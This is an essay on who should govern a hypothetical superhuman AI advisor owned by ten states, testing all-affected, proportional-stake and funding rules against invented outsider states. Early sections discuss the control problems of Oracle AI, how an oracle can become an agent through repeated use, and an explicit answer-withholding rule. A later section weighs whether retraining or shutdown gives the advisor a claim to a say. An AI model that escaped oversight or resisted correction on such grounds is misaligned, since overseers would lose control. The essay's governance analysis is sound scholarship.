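# Who Should Govern a Shared Superhuman AI Advisor: Everyone Affected, Everyone Subject to Its Rules, or Those Who Pay

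## The shared advisor and the question of who belongs to its demos

The boundary problem is the question of who should have the right to take part in which collective decision. Every democracy, from a sailing club to a federation of states, has a demos, the group of people who decide together as equals. Theorists have argued at length over how a demos should decide and much less over who belongs to it. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) presents the question of membership as fundamental and still under-studied. This neglect usually does little visible harm, because states and their citizenship laws already supply a list of voters.

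A superhuman AI system that several states own together would have no existing list of who belongs to its demos. Its owners would decide what people may ask it and who reads the answers, and those decisions would affect countries that have no part in running it. Control could go to everyone the decisions affect, everyone they bind or coerce, or those who fund the system, and each rule picks out a different set of people.

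### A system that only answers questions

The advisor is a hypothetical AI system that answers questions better than the best human experts but does not itself act on the answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a similar system called Oracle AI, which can act on the world only by answering questions. They hoped this restriction would make a superintelligent machine safer, but concluded that even this design poses considerable control problems. Nick Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims without waiting for commands. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, each type can more or less imitate the others.

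*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how answering questions could lead to acting. A user asks the system what to do next to reach a goal, does it, reports the result and asks again. After enough rounds, the user and the system together behave as an agent, though nobody has altered the system.

Some writers doubt that an oracle could lack goals. The reading-group guide quotes an old argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a system answering a hard question has to choose what information to gather and which lines of thought to follow, and that choosing well already takes a goal. Yoshua Bengio's group has proposed a design, Scientist AI, that would meet at least part of this worry. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. Software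 turns raw text into labelled records. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe is recorded as evidence that the company made the announcement, which leaves open whether the product is safe. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the records. Ordinary code around the Predictor then releases the answer or holds it back. During training the Predictor gets no feedback about the effects of its answers on the world, so training cannot reward an answer for steering events. The system still selects which intermediate arguments to weigh, as Yudkowsky expected, but the design tries to leave out any preference about how the world turns out.

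Nobody has built the advisor as of October 2026. Bengio and his co-authors give requirements for the labelling stage but no finished algorithm, and their accuracy claims hold in the limit of large data and computing power. The leading companies are instead building agents, which plan and carry out work, and which outdo specialists at some tasks and fail at others. It is also unclear how much foresight any machine could have. Brenner (2026), writing about intelligence agencies in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that gaps in the data and the nature of AI reasoning will leave even the most capable system unable to prevent every surprise or replace strategic decision-making. The advisor only has to beat the best human experts, who also face gaps in the data, and somebody else still has to decide what to do with its answers.

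### Why control of the answers is power

Even if the design works and the machine has no aims of its own, the people who control it still have theirs. The safety argument of the 2026 paper does not cover deliberate misuse by humans, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues left it to technical guardrails, security measures and law. Bostrom also points out in his chapter that people can misuse an oracle even when it works exactly as intended.

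Much of the power comes from knowing something before others do. A treasury that learns in March that the autumn harvest will fail can buy food before others know of the shortage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how exclusive access to advanced AI would help someone planning a coup or a slower erosion of democracy, by providing political strategy, propaganda, and a search for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. Owners also decide what kind of advice the system gives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines one superintelligent advisor that readily helps a politician pursue narrow self-interest and another that refuses and offers only advice with prosocial aims. It adds that if only a small group can consult such a system, the rest of society may find it hard to hold that group to account.

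It is unclear how bad this would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, but denies that concentration alone amounts to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Wide access has its own dangers, because it makes powerful capabilities harder to monitor. The case for giving outsiders a say needs only the weaker claim that control over the advisor affects other people's lives.

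Superior knowledge also doesn't settle who should be in charge. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) takes from the philosopher David Estlund the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring a right to rule from greater knowledge. A doctor knows more than the patient about an operation but still needs the patient's consent. If expertise doesn't give the expert a right to rule, it even more plainly gives no such right to the states that own the expert.

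### Ten members and three outsiders

Suppose that a consortium of ten states, with 1.5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, jointly owns and runs an advisor. State A has 340 million people and pays 52% of the cost. One other member pays 8%, and the remaining eight pay 5% each. A's share of the consortium is therefore one-tenth by number of states, about 23% by population, and more than half by funding. The other 6.7 billion people, roughly 82% of humanity, live in states outside the consortium. These people and their states are outsiders, and three outsider states have quite different relationships to the advisor.

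L's ministries consult the advisor under a licence and have come to plan hospitals and power stations around its answers. L has no seat in the consortium, which writes the licence and can change its terms.

G has 100 million people, imports much of its grain, and has never asked the advisor anything. When the advisor forecasts a poor harvest, a consortium member buys grain early, and the price has gone up by the time G's buyers reach the market. Nobody in the consortium wishes G harm or has given it an order.

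The advisor has not yet affected N, which holds no licence and has lost nothing through anyone else's use of it. That could change with the next question someone asks, for instance about a river that N shares with a member.

### Decisions about the advisor and decisions on its answers

The consortium sets the advisor's access rules, which determine who may ask questions, which questions the advisor refuses, and who sees the answers, including whether the public does. It also sets fees and can shut the system down. Those who ask then make their own decisions, as when a member's grain agency decides to buy grain or a ministry in L decides where to put a hospital.

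Different bodies are responsible for these two sets, so a valid complaint about one may be misplaced if made about the other. L's hospital is L's business, however good the advice behind it. The grain purchase is harder to place because the member's government made it and answers to its own voters for it, but the consortium's rules let that government see the forecast while G could not. If the consortium published harvest forecasts to everyone at the same time, the member would lose its head start, but its grain agency would still decide what to buy. So G would benefit from a say in the access rules even if it has no claim to a say in another country's grain policy.

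Some decisions about the advisor only look technical. The Scientist AI design is a useful example because its rule for withholding answers is explicit. The designers name a harmful event, H, and the code around the Predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

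Suppose, with invented figures, that H is a severe food shortage in G, and that its probability is 10% if the harvest forecast stays unreleased and 20% if a member reads it. The log-odds rise by 0.81, from about −2.20 to −1.39, so the system withholds the forecast when α is 0.5 and releases it when α is 1. If the consortium instead defines H as a food shortage inside the ten member states, the forecast adds no risk that the rule counts, because it helps a member to stock up, and the system releases it at any threshold above zero. The outcome changes with the definition of H and the value of α that people choose, while the Predictor stays the same.

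Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of H as a normative decision for humans and call it a very difficult question that they do not resolve. Their rule also assumes that not answering is the cautious option, but it may be dangerous not to answer a question about an epidemic in L. The paper sets such cases aside for separate analysis.

The advisor also has to choose what to announce when a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If it announces a grain shortage, importers hoard and the price climbs, but if it announces a calm market, they don't hoard and the price holds. Either forecast might come true, so the advisor can't choose between them by accuracy. The 2026 paper requires explicit, audited criteria for the choice, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely. G would care a lot about who writes those criteria and whose harm is counted.

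### The boundary problem and its regress

Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, states the boundary problem as "Who should be entitled to participate in which democratic decision-making?" The label comes from Frederick Whelan, who wrote about the problem in 1983. Robert Dahl discussed related questions as the problem of inclusion and the problem of the unit, and Robert Goodin speaks of constituting the demos. Andrić notes that an answer has to match persons with decisions, so the consortium could fix a bad match either by admitting more people to a decision or by no longer making that decision and keeping its membership as it is.

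David Miller, in a chapter of Bowman's volume, divides the problem further into who takes part in the deciding body (its constituency), where and to whom its decisions apply (its domain), and which matters it decides (its scope). The consortium's constituency is its ten members, and its scope runs from access rules to shutdown. Its domain is harder to define, because the access rules apply to L through its licence, while G is affected without holding one.

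A vote cannot by itself settle who belongs to the constituency, because the electorate has to be chosen first. Suppose the consortium calls a vote on whether G's people should share in writing the access rules. If each member state has one vote, six of them can keep G out. If votes are allocated by payment, A decides alone. If the 1.5 billion people of the member states vote, they have a motive to refuse, because 100 million new voters would cut the weight of each existing vote by about 6%. If all 8.2 billion people in the world vote, the members' citizens make up only 18% of the electorate and may well lose. The result depends on the choice of electorate. A vote on that choice would need its own electorate, and so on, which theorists call a regress.

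The motive to refuse is a real concern. Goodin, writing in the same volume, gives the example of the British reform of 1832. Before the reform, a radical newspaper trusted that those who won the vote would help the rest get it. Once the middle classes had the vote, they turned to conserving institutions they had been inclined to attack.

Plausible electorates disagree here about who belongs to the demos, so something other than a vote has to end the regress. In practice, this usually means that some states meet, agree on terms and sign, and the signatories become the members. Whelan accepted that however impeccable a community's voting may be, its results partly reflect "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions that defined the community in the first place". Goodin reads Whelan as denying that any principle could determine the demos, and finds this unsatisfactory because it would undermine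 the democratic legitimacy of everything a demos goes on to enact.

Goodin seems right that the matter cannot rest there. The regress rules out a procedure, but people can still give reasons for or against including G, and those reasons are good or bad regardless of who votes on them. Reasons cannot supply the authority that a vote confers, though. If the ten founders adopt the best available rule of membership, they still adopt it for everyone else without asking them. This is some reason to want a rule that people outside the founding group could accept, and to leave the rule open to revision once more people have a voice in it.

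### A say and a vote

So far "taking part" has covered both having a say, which is any real influence on a decision, and having a vote, which is a formal share in making it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, list several ways to have influence without a vote: speaking in a council or at the United Nations, joining a protest march, writing an opinion piece, or belonging to a union that bargains with an employer. They also count a passive form, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. G could have a say of this last kind if the consortium had to assess the effect on grain importers before it released a harvest forecast, but only if these assessments sometimes changed the consortium's decisions.

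L may already have a say, because it can threaten to drop its licence. The threat will carry some weight if the consortium wants L's fees or goodwill. But this influence is precarious, and it shrinks as L's ministries come to depend on the advisor's answers.

A member can have a vote but no say in the decision. If the consortium decides by simple majority and weights votes by payment, the other nine members hold 48% of the votes between them, so they cannot change the result even if they all vote together. Their formal position is better than L's, but they may have less influence over the access rules.

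Influence alone is too broad, since sabotage also influences decisions. Fung and Gray open with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texas billionaire sets out to cool the planet on his own. Countries whose climate would suffer have no democratic way to object, so they send spies, and one of them sends soldiers. Democratic theorists want influence that people have a right to and can use without resorting to force.

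Dahl's version of the principle that everyone affected should have a say gives them a "right to participate" in government, and Andrić also states the rival principles in terms of participation in a decision. In Fung and Gray's version, those affected need only be able to influence the decision. Showing that G deserves influence over the access rules therefore does not show that G deserves a vote on them.

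## A say for everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. G's people pay more for grain because a consortium member read the harvest forecast first, so they seem to be the kind of outsiders the principle should protect. How many other people the principle includes depends on what counts as an effect, and its supporters disagree widely about that.

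### From joint guardians to the vote

The principle descends, at least in name, from the Roman private law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". Melissa Lane, in Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), traces a well-known form of it to a law of 531, under Justinian. When several guardians shared the care of one ward, all of them had to consent before anyone could end the arrangement. "All" therefore meant a few named office-holders, any of whom could block the decision.

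Lagerspetz (2015) criticises the modern principle in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, and a later Finnish version, *Vaikutusperiaate ja demokratia*, adds some history. The medieval maxim governed decisions inside bodies such as guilds and monasteries. After Magna Carta, an English king who consulted all his barons counted as having consulted "all", even if his decisions changed the life of every subject. The maxim therefore protected people who were already clearly members, whereas theorists now want the principle to determine who the members are. The earliest statement of the modern version that Lagerspetz could find was Robert Dahl's, from 1970.

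Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but Fung and Gray recount that he raised doubts almost at once. A city might need one electorate for its schools and another for its zoning. People who pay more tax might ask for more voice. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because American politics affected them so much.

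Several contributors to Fung and Gray's volume see cases like the last one as a reason to reconsider who votes. They apply the principle to companies and charities as well as governments, but they differ in how far they take it. In its modest use, somebody should investigate if a decision harms people who have no influence over it, which would get G a hearing. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi has developed a test of this kind for global institutions. In its most ambitious use, the principle is the foundation of democracy and determines who belongs to the demos, which could get G a vote.

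### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) takes the ambitious use of the all-affected principle to its limit. Its first premise is that people whose interests a decision affects should share in making it. Goodin supports this premise in *Democratically Binding* (2011) by attacking the view that history settles who belongs to a community and democracy concerns only how its members decide. On that view, a state where one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one where every adult could, and campaigners for women's votes could not have appealed to democracy. Goodin treats these implications as absurd. But his argument does not count against the all-subjected principle, because women already lived under the laws they wanted to help make.

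His other steps concern what it means to affect someone. Suppose the consortium votes on how to use 1,000 spare hours of running time. The ballot lists two projects, a study of a disease that threatens G's wheat and a model of floods on the river that N shares with a member. Each project would help only the country it concerns.

On one reading, only those a decision actually affects may vote on it. If the wheat study wins, the decision affects only G, so only G should have voted, and if the flood model wins, only N should have voted. Nobody can therefore know who should vote until the vote is over. Either choice of voters would also turn out to be correct, because G voting alone would choose the wheat study and so be the only state affected, and N voting alone would likewise choose the flood model.

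The natural fix is to give a vote to everyone whom any option on the ballot could affect. G and N then both vote, whichever project wins. L's ministries would have liked the advisor to spend the hours checking designs for a new power station, but nobody put that project on the ballot, so L still has no vote. Whoever writes the ballot therefore also chooses the voters. The Finnish version of Lagerspetz's paper suggests the opposite conclusion, that if nobody even discusses giving a resource to some group, this may show that the group needs more power in the process.

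Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. His last premise, an empirical one, is that just about every decision has some possible outcome that would probably affect just about everyone in the world. The consortium could spend its 1,000 hours on a disease in Peru or a drought in Chad, and everyone who might have gained has an interest in where the hours go. Goodin concludes, in a passage quoted by Lagerspetz, that we should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He concedes that this may be wildly impractical and looks for second-best arrangements. Lagerspetz rejects the principle as a foundation for democracy but thinks this reading of it is the only coherent one.

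A universal vote would include some people with nothing at stake, but Goodin argues that they do no harm. He assumes that people vote purely on their interests, so these people will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and those with something at stake will decide the result.

Random votes cancel out well enough for a large group to get its way. If all 100 million people in G vote for the wheat study while the other 8.1 billion people toss coins, the margin among the coin-tossers will typically be about 90,000 votes, the square root of their number, and G wins easily. The method works less well for small groups. If a town of 1,000 votes unanimously alongside a million coin-tossers, the coin-tossers will overturn the town's choice about one time in six.

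Lagerspetz objects that people don't vote this way. They vote on trivial or mistaken interests, on old prejudices, and on preferences about how others should live. If only 51% of the other 8.1 billion people prefer the flood model because they have seen more footage of floods than of wheat disease, their margin is 162 million votes, and G loses even if all 100 million of its people vote against it. Including everyone can therefore let people with almost nothing at stake outvote those with the most at stake. Some theorists respond by weighting votes by stake, which is a separate question from who gets a vote.

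### Why the advisor makes his premises easier to grant

The step to "any possible agenda" is easier to defend for the advisor than for most organisations, because the advisor takes questions on any subject. A fisheries commission could in theory vote on hospital funding, but it has no staff, money or powers for that, and a critic can fairly ask why such a remote possibility should give strangers a vote.

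The strength of a person's claim also depends on the number of questions. Suppose for illustration that members ask 1,000 questions a day and that each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously affecting a given person in N. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one answer seriously affects that person is about 31% after a year and 97% after ten years. So the person can have a strong claim to a say in the access rules, which govern all the questions, but almost no claim to a say in any one question.

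This depends on the size of the chance. If it were one in a billion, the probability after ten years would be below 0.4%, and Goodin's claim that the decision "probably" affects the person would be false. Nobody knows the figure, because nobody has built the advisor. The consortium could also lower the chance by limiting the advisor to, say, bridge design. On Goodin's reading, that choice would affect everyone who might have benefited from answers on other subjects, so they would still have a claim to vote on whether to impose the limit.

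### Narrower versions

Goodin's later proposal is less demanding. In a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he ties joint decision-making to how often, widely, deeply and certainly people's lives interact. Neighbours once ranked highest on all four measures, which justified territorial electorates, but distant people may now rank as high. Where only some of a state's laws systematically affect distant people, he suggests letting them vote on those laws alone. G might then vote on who sees harvest forecasts and leave the salaries of the consortium's staff to the members.

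Other versions count only important effects or interests. Lagerspetz's own formulation gives competent adults an equal right to take part if and only if a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. Mark Warren's chapter, *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties the principle to essential interests, and Fung and Gray report that he singles out self-development and self-determination. Under both versions, someone must still judge which effects are significant or which interests are essential.

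The political philosopher Carol Gould sets a more exact threshold in *Taming Economic Power*. She gives people a right to democratic input whenever a decision or proposed policy could seriously affect their chances of fulfilling their basic human rights. She calls a right basic if it protects something people need for any life activity at all, rather than something they need to flourish. Input can range from a hearing in a public forum to a full and equal vote. Decision-makers have to hear from distant people rather than imagine what they need. In some cases where outsiders stand to be more affected than the decision-makers, she would require full participation or representation.

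Gould reaches this position partly through objections to Goodin. She argues that a worldwide vote on everything would neglect the specific concerns of local communities and give each person a tiny say in the result. Forming a new electorate for each decision would be cumbersome, and somebody would have to decide who counted as affected, which could bring back the regress or reproduce existing power relations. She therefore reserves full and equal membership for people who pursue shared goals in a common institution, and applies the all-affected principle to outsiders whom the institution affects.

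Applied to the vote on the spare running time, the versions give these results:

| Who has a claim? | L | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the decision actually affects | No | Only if the wheat study wins | Only if the flood model wins |
| People an option on the ballot could affect | No | Yes | Yes |
| People any possible agenda could affect (Goodin, 2007) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People an option on the ballot could affect significantly | No | Yes, if the disease threatens much of the crop | Yes, if the floods would do serious damage |
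| People whose basic human rights an option on the ballot could seriously affect (Gould) | No | Yes, if a lost crop would leave people hungry | Yes, if the floods would endanger lives |

L drops out of the last two rows because nobody listed its project. A threshold sets how large an effect must be but not which outcomes count, so whoever writes the agenda can still choose the voters. Gould's version works better for decisions about standing access rules. A rule that lets members ask how to make a pathogen more contagious affects the security of all 8.2 billion people, so all of them have a claim to input on it. A small rise in L's licence fee affects L, but it would pass Gould's threshold only if it put something like hospital care at risk.

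### Choices that are not theirs to vote on

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her decision will greatly affect all of them, but only she has a right to make it. Joseph Carens, who discusses the case in Fung and Gray's *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), agrees that it is a problem for careless, general statements of the principle.

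Thomas Christiano replies in *Taming Economic Power* that some interests are protected, meaning that a person may pursue them without anyone else's permission. His examples are the choice of friends and partners and perhaps basic questions of conscience. In a 2024 chapter, Goodin replies instead that the principle determines who should vote on matters that ought to be settled by voting, while a separate principle of limited government determines which matters those are. Both replies handle the marriage case, but each adds a second principle, and in harder cases the answer depends mostly on that second principle.

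If a woman in a member state asks the advisor whether to leave her husband, any plausible list of protected interests would include hers, however much the answer affects him. But a government's decision to buy up grain is not intimate, and the harm to G is large. Anyone who wants to shield the purchase from G's influence needs an argument about national self-government, which Nozick's example doesn't supply.

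Carens adds that the example obscures the limits on the woman's choice. When Nozick published it in the 1970s, the law would not have let her marry another woman. Choosing among the suitors was up to her alone, but the marriage laws were a public matter. Similarly, what a user asks the advisor may be her own affair, but the access rules affect too many people to be the ten members' private business.

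Nozick also imagined people who borrow a bus for a year, come to depend on it, and demand a say when the owner wants it back. The consortium could compare L's ministries to these borrowers. The owner's refusal to give them a say seems reasonable because everyone accepts that the bus is his. The example cannot settle L's claim, because it is disputed whether paying for the advisor gives the consortium an equally exclusive title to it. But it suggests that dependence alone is a weak ground for a say, particularly since L took its licence from a body that could change the terms.

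### The cure that N never heard of

Whether a decision affects someone depends on what the decision is compared with. Suppose the advisor gives a member's health ministry a complete cure for a fever, and the consortium decides to keep it secret. The fever kills 2,000 people a year in N, and N's government never learns that a cure exists.

In N, 2,000 people die each year, as many as before the advisor existed, so the secrecy has changed nothing compared with that time. But publishing the consortium's cure would save 2,000 lives a year. N's claim to a say in the decision depends on whether the secrecy should be compared with the past or with a world in which the cure is published, and that can't be determined from the principle alone.

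*The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* interprets Frederick Whelan and Ben Saunders as holding that burdens and costs give people a claim to inclusion but benefits do not. Lagerspetz thinks this is so clear that writers usually don't mention it. On this view, N has to show that the consortium's silence imposes a cost, even though nobody in N is worse off than before. N could answer that it had a right to the cure, but then its claim would rest on a theory of rights, and the effect on N would add little.

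The Finnish version of Lagerspetz's paper shows why appealing to causes doesn't help. People say that a bridge collapsed because officials postponed the repair, so an omission can count as a cause. But if we count the omission as a cause because the officials were responsible for the bridge, we cannot then use the causal link to work out who was responsible. Similarly, if the consortium's silence causes the deaths in N only because the consortium owed N the cure, the deaths cannot explain why it owed N anything.

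Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value to that person between the possible outcomes of the decision. This gives a usable baseline without anyone having to consult the past or settle who had a right to what. The consortium can publish the secret or keep it, and for a fever patient in N the difference is life or death.

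The drawback is that missed benefits now count as much as harms, so anyone who could have used a secret answer has some stake in the secrecy rules, which leads back towards Goodin's universal vote. Adding Gould's threshold would limit who gets a say, since missing out on a cure for a deadly fever would meet it and missing out on a better formula for house paint would not. The combination seems to be the best available answer for N, provided the right to be heard applies to the general rule on secrecy, because N cannot ask for a hearing about a cure it has never heard of.

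### Whether the principle can still draw a boundary

Lagerspetz's main objection is that Goodin's version of the principle defeats its purpose. Theorists liked the principle because they thought it could determine where one demos ends and another begins. In Goodin's version, the ideal demos has no boundary, so the principle can't help draw the boundary that any workable arrangement needs.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has compared the principle to utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximise total well-being. Nobody can calculate total well-being before every choice, but it may still be the standard by which we judge practical rules. Universal inclusion could likewise be the ideal by which we judge real institutions. Tännsjö similarly argues that a principle too vague to settle every dispute may still settle some.

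Lagerspetz replies that the comparison fails because utilitarianism has a single quantity to maximise, so one rule can in theory come closer to the ideal than another. Closeness to universal inclusion is harder to measure. If a vote of all 8.2 billion people is impossible, it does not follow that the consortium should choose the largest electorate it can manage, for example its own 1.5 billion people plus those of every licensed state. The obstacle to a world vote, such as a lack of shared information, may rule out the next largest electorate too. The larger electorate could also be worse for G, which holds no licence, because licensed states might vote with the members to keep the forecasts private, and G would then face a bigger majority.

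Lagerspetz seems right that the consortium cannot use the universal version alone to decide whom to admit next. But under that version, the ten founders can no longer defend the present membership by claiming that nobody else has an interest in the access rules. The narrower versions give some guidance on admission. When the subject is harvest forecasts, they put G ahead of a country that grows all its own grain, and Lagerspetz himself allows that a much weaker form of the principle may be plausible. Limiting the subject matter also helps. Under the proposal in Goodin's 2024 chapter, local bodies would decide whatever they can decide effectively, so a wide electorate could vote on a few access rules while the members decided the rest.

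### People who do not exist yet

The advisor's answers could affect people born centuries from now, who cannot vote today. Goodin accepts that their interests count, but doubts that giving them guardians, as courts do for children, would work over long periods. If everyone has two children, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin prints 256), and each of them has 1,024 ancestors in that person's generation with an equally strong tie. Nobody can feel a special responsibility for so many strangers. Goodin would instead write duties to future people into law, perhaps with a commissioner to enforce them, and he considers it undemocratic for a majority to ignore those duties.

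Tännsjö argues that if our decisions affect people who cannot take part in them, the principle that everyone affected should take part demands the impossible. One could limit the principle to those who can take part, but he rejects this revision because leaving out the people with most at stake may bias the result towards everyone else. He suggests that it might then be better to include none of the people affected.

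Tännsjö's solution is to deny that political decisions affect people in the distant future. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist as a result. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose between two policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other one. Suppose the advisor designs a cheap power station whose waste poisons wells in 2300. If the consortium had withheld the design, different people would be alive then, so its release has not made those who drink from the wells worse off, provided their lives are worth living. Tännsjö still thinks such a release could be wrong. He wants living voters to treat such choices as moral questions with right answers, which they might find by deliberating and voting, instead of trying to add up the interests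 of the unborn.

The argument saves the principle, but it gives the poisoned community no claim under a principle meant to protect people from other people's decisions. It also has exceptions. Tännsjö grants that someone who hides a tin of poisoned food can harm a person who finds it generations later. The advisor could cause similar harm if the consortium sealed a dangerous answer in an archive and someone opened it in 2300, because the sealed file would not have influenced who was born.

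Arrhenius offers a way to keep the principle without this argument. Whelan claims that democratic theory cannot solve the boundary problem. Arrhenius replies that a theory may state an ideal, and that political systems may come more or less close to it however they arose. If he is right, the impossibility of including future people does not refute the principle, but it does limit what they can get from it. Tännsjö and Lagerspetz both point out that a representative of the unborn is accountable to nobody, because the unborn cannot authorise or dismiss anyone. Future people therefore cannot be members of the demos, although living voters can bind themselves to protect them.

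### The advisor as a member

The consortium's decisions also affect the advisor, which the members can retrain or switch off. Whether this gives the advisor a claim to a say depends on whether it has interests. It is sensible to count only the interests of beings that can have experiences, such as pleasure and pain. In a thin sense, anything organised towards a goal has an interest in reaching it, including a system trained to answer well. But viruses also have interests in this sense, and few people would support giving them a say. A stricter test, such as the ability to form and pursue a plan of life, would exclude the interests of infants.

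Some beings, such as infants, can suffer and so have interests that count, but cannot take part in a decision. A machine might be able to argue and vote but have nothing of its own to gain or lose. The all-affected principle would give such a machine no claim to a say, however intelligent it was. If a machine could both suffer and deliberate, the principle would give it a claim even though it is not human.

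The advisor itself seems a poor candidate for a say. Its answers show ability but are weak evidence about whether it has experiences, and if the consortium used the Scientist AI design, the machine might have no preferences to frustrate. But there is no agreed test for experience in machines. If doubts arose, the consortium would probably decide the question, and because it owns the machine, it would have a motive to conclude that the machine has no interests.

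## Equal votes or votes in proportion to stakes

The all-affected principle addresses who should have a say, but not how large each person's say should be. If people have a claim to take part because a decision affects their interests, those with more at stake seem to have a stronger claim. In *Vaikutusperiaate ja demokratia*, Lagerspetz treats this as a problem for the principle, because it is by no means obvious that participation rights should be equal if they rest on interests. *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022) quotes a 2009 passage in which David Miller accepted the inference. He thought anyone applying the principle should try to match each person's influence to how much the outcome will affect them.

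If everyone had an equal vote on the harvest forecasts, G's 100 million people would have almost no chance of outvoting the members' 1.5 billion, but weighting votes by stake could put G in control.

### The proportionality principle

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed replacing equal power as the democratic ideal with a different principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much better or worse they would do under one option than under another. It covers human flourishing rather than just money, and feeling strongly about an issue doesn't increase it. Equal votes are then a special case, suitable for general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. People with no stake get no vote, so if N grows all its own grain, its people get no vote on harvest forecasts.

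Defenders of equal votes usually appeal to equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes are themselves disrespectful, because they subject some people to the will of others who have little at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue from autonomy that a person should decide alone on matters that concern only her and, by extension, that people with more at stake in a shared decision should have more power over it.

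Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar view with a case of three voters and three proposals. Suppose the voters come from L, G and N. One proposal protects L's licence, another publishes harvest forecasts, and the third gives N notice of questions about its river. Each voter cares enormously about one proposal and would slightly prefer the other two to fail. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so each voter loses on the proposal she cares about most. With votes weighted by stakes, all three pass if each voter's stake in her own proposal is larger than the other two voters' combined stakes in it. Angell and Huseby would therefore weight each person's vote separately for each decision, by how much that decision affects her.

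Fung's *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013) applies the idea to organisations rather than single decisions. On his version, people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. G would qualify if members traded on the forecasts every year, or if a single bad year left its people hungry. Fung says it is natural to read the principle as giving people influence in proportion to how much they are affected, but he doesn't work out the details.

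Fung would also keep revising who is included, in answer to Goodin's objection that nobody can know whom a decision actually affects until after the vote. Two neighbouring towns can govern themselves separately until one builds power plants that emit toxins into the other, and then the second town gains a claim to influence the first. This could work for grain, because G could use one year's losses to claim a say before the next harvest. It would help much less with a harm that happens once, such as someone releasing a pathogen with help from one of the advisor's answers.

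### The grain decision worked through

Suppose the consortium can either let its members read harvest forecasts first or publish them to everyone at the same time. If members read them first, each person in the member states gains 1 unit, through slightly cheaper food, and each person in G loses 20. These figures are invented and leave out every other country. A's 340 million people have a total stake of 340 million units, the other nine members have 1,160 million, and G has 2,000 million, which is 57.1% of the 3,500 million total.

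If everyone votes for their own interests, the rules give these results:

| Votes allocated by | A | Other nine members | G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 21.25% | 72.5% | 6.25% | Members read first |
| Stakes, with G at 20 per head | 9.7% | 33.1% | 57.1% | Forecasts published |
| Stakes, with G at 5 per head | 17% | 58% | 25% | Members read first |
| Payment | 52% | 48% | 0% | Members read first |

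The result changes when G's stake passes 15 per head, because at that point its 100 million people have as much at stake in total as the members' 1.5 billion.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that a vote weighted in this way picks the option with the larger total benefit, provided that people vote according to their interests. Each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, so an option wins if the total gains from it exceed the total losses. If G's stake is 20, the members gain 1,500 million units from reading first and G loses 2,000 million, so publication is better by 500 million. If G's stake is 5, G loses only 500 million, and the weighted vote keeps the forecasts private. The method also ranks all the options on a single scale, so it avoids the cycles that equal votes sometimes produce, in which one majority prefers x to y, another y to z, and another z to x.

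Their full version can also give priority to people who are badly off. It uses a function f under which a gain counts for more when the person has less. A person's weight in a choice between x and y is |f(x) − f(y)|, where x and y are how well off that person is under each option. Suppose that reading first raises a person in a member state from 100 to 101 and lowers a person in G from 30 to 25. If stakes are taken at face value, G's stake is 5 per head and the forecasts stay private. If f is the natural logarithm, the member's gain becomes 0.00995 and the loss in G becomes 0.182, about 18 times as much. G then has 55% of the votes and the forecasts are made public. The harvest and the prices are the same in both cases, and only the extra weight given to the poor differs.

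A stake also depends on which two options are being compared, so G can't have one fixed weight for every decision about grain. If the choice were between publishing at noon and at one o'clock, G's stake would be close to zero.

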